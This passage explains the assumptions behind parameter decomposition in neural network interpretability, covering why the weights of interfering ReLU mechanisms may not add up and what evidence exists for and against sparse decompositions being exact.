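The example also shows the difference between two assumptions. The weaker one is that for every set of mechanisms we might want to keep, there are weights that implement exactly that set. The neuron satisfies it, since we can keep either mechanism by deleting the other one's input weight. Parameter decomposition relies on the stronger assumption that the weights for two mechanisms together are the sum of the weights for each one alone. The neuron violates this unless we count the shared bias separately.

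Neurons with many active inputs are harder to decompose. Whether a ReLU neuron switches on depends on the sum of its inputs, so removing one mechanism's weights can change how the neuron responds to another. Many supposedly inactive mechanisms could each shift the sum slightly and together shift it a lot. The network's output would then depend on all of them to some extent, and no sparse decomposition would be exact. Different runs might find different approximations.

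The developers reply that training favors keeping unrelated mechanisms apart, because interference causes errors. In theoretical constructions that pack many circuits into one layer, the circuits' weights add up to the layer's weights, and the interference stays small. Bushnaq and colleagues also roughly measured how strongly feed-forward subcomponents in their language model interact at shared neurons. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others.

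These are reasons for optimism, but the constructions are not trained networks, and the measurement doesn't show how much the interactions affect the output. The toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons once seemed to be a trained example of many circuits sharing neurons, but later analysis suggests it probably works differently. A trained network known to compute with many circuits that share neurons would provide a more direct test, because researchers could check whether the circuits' weights add up to the network's weights.
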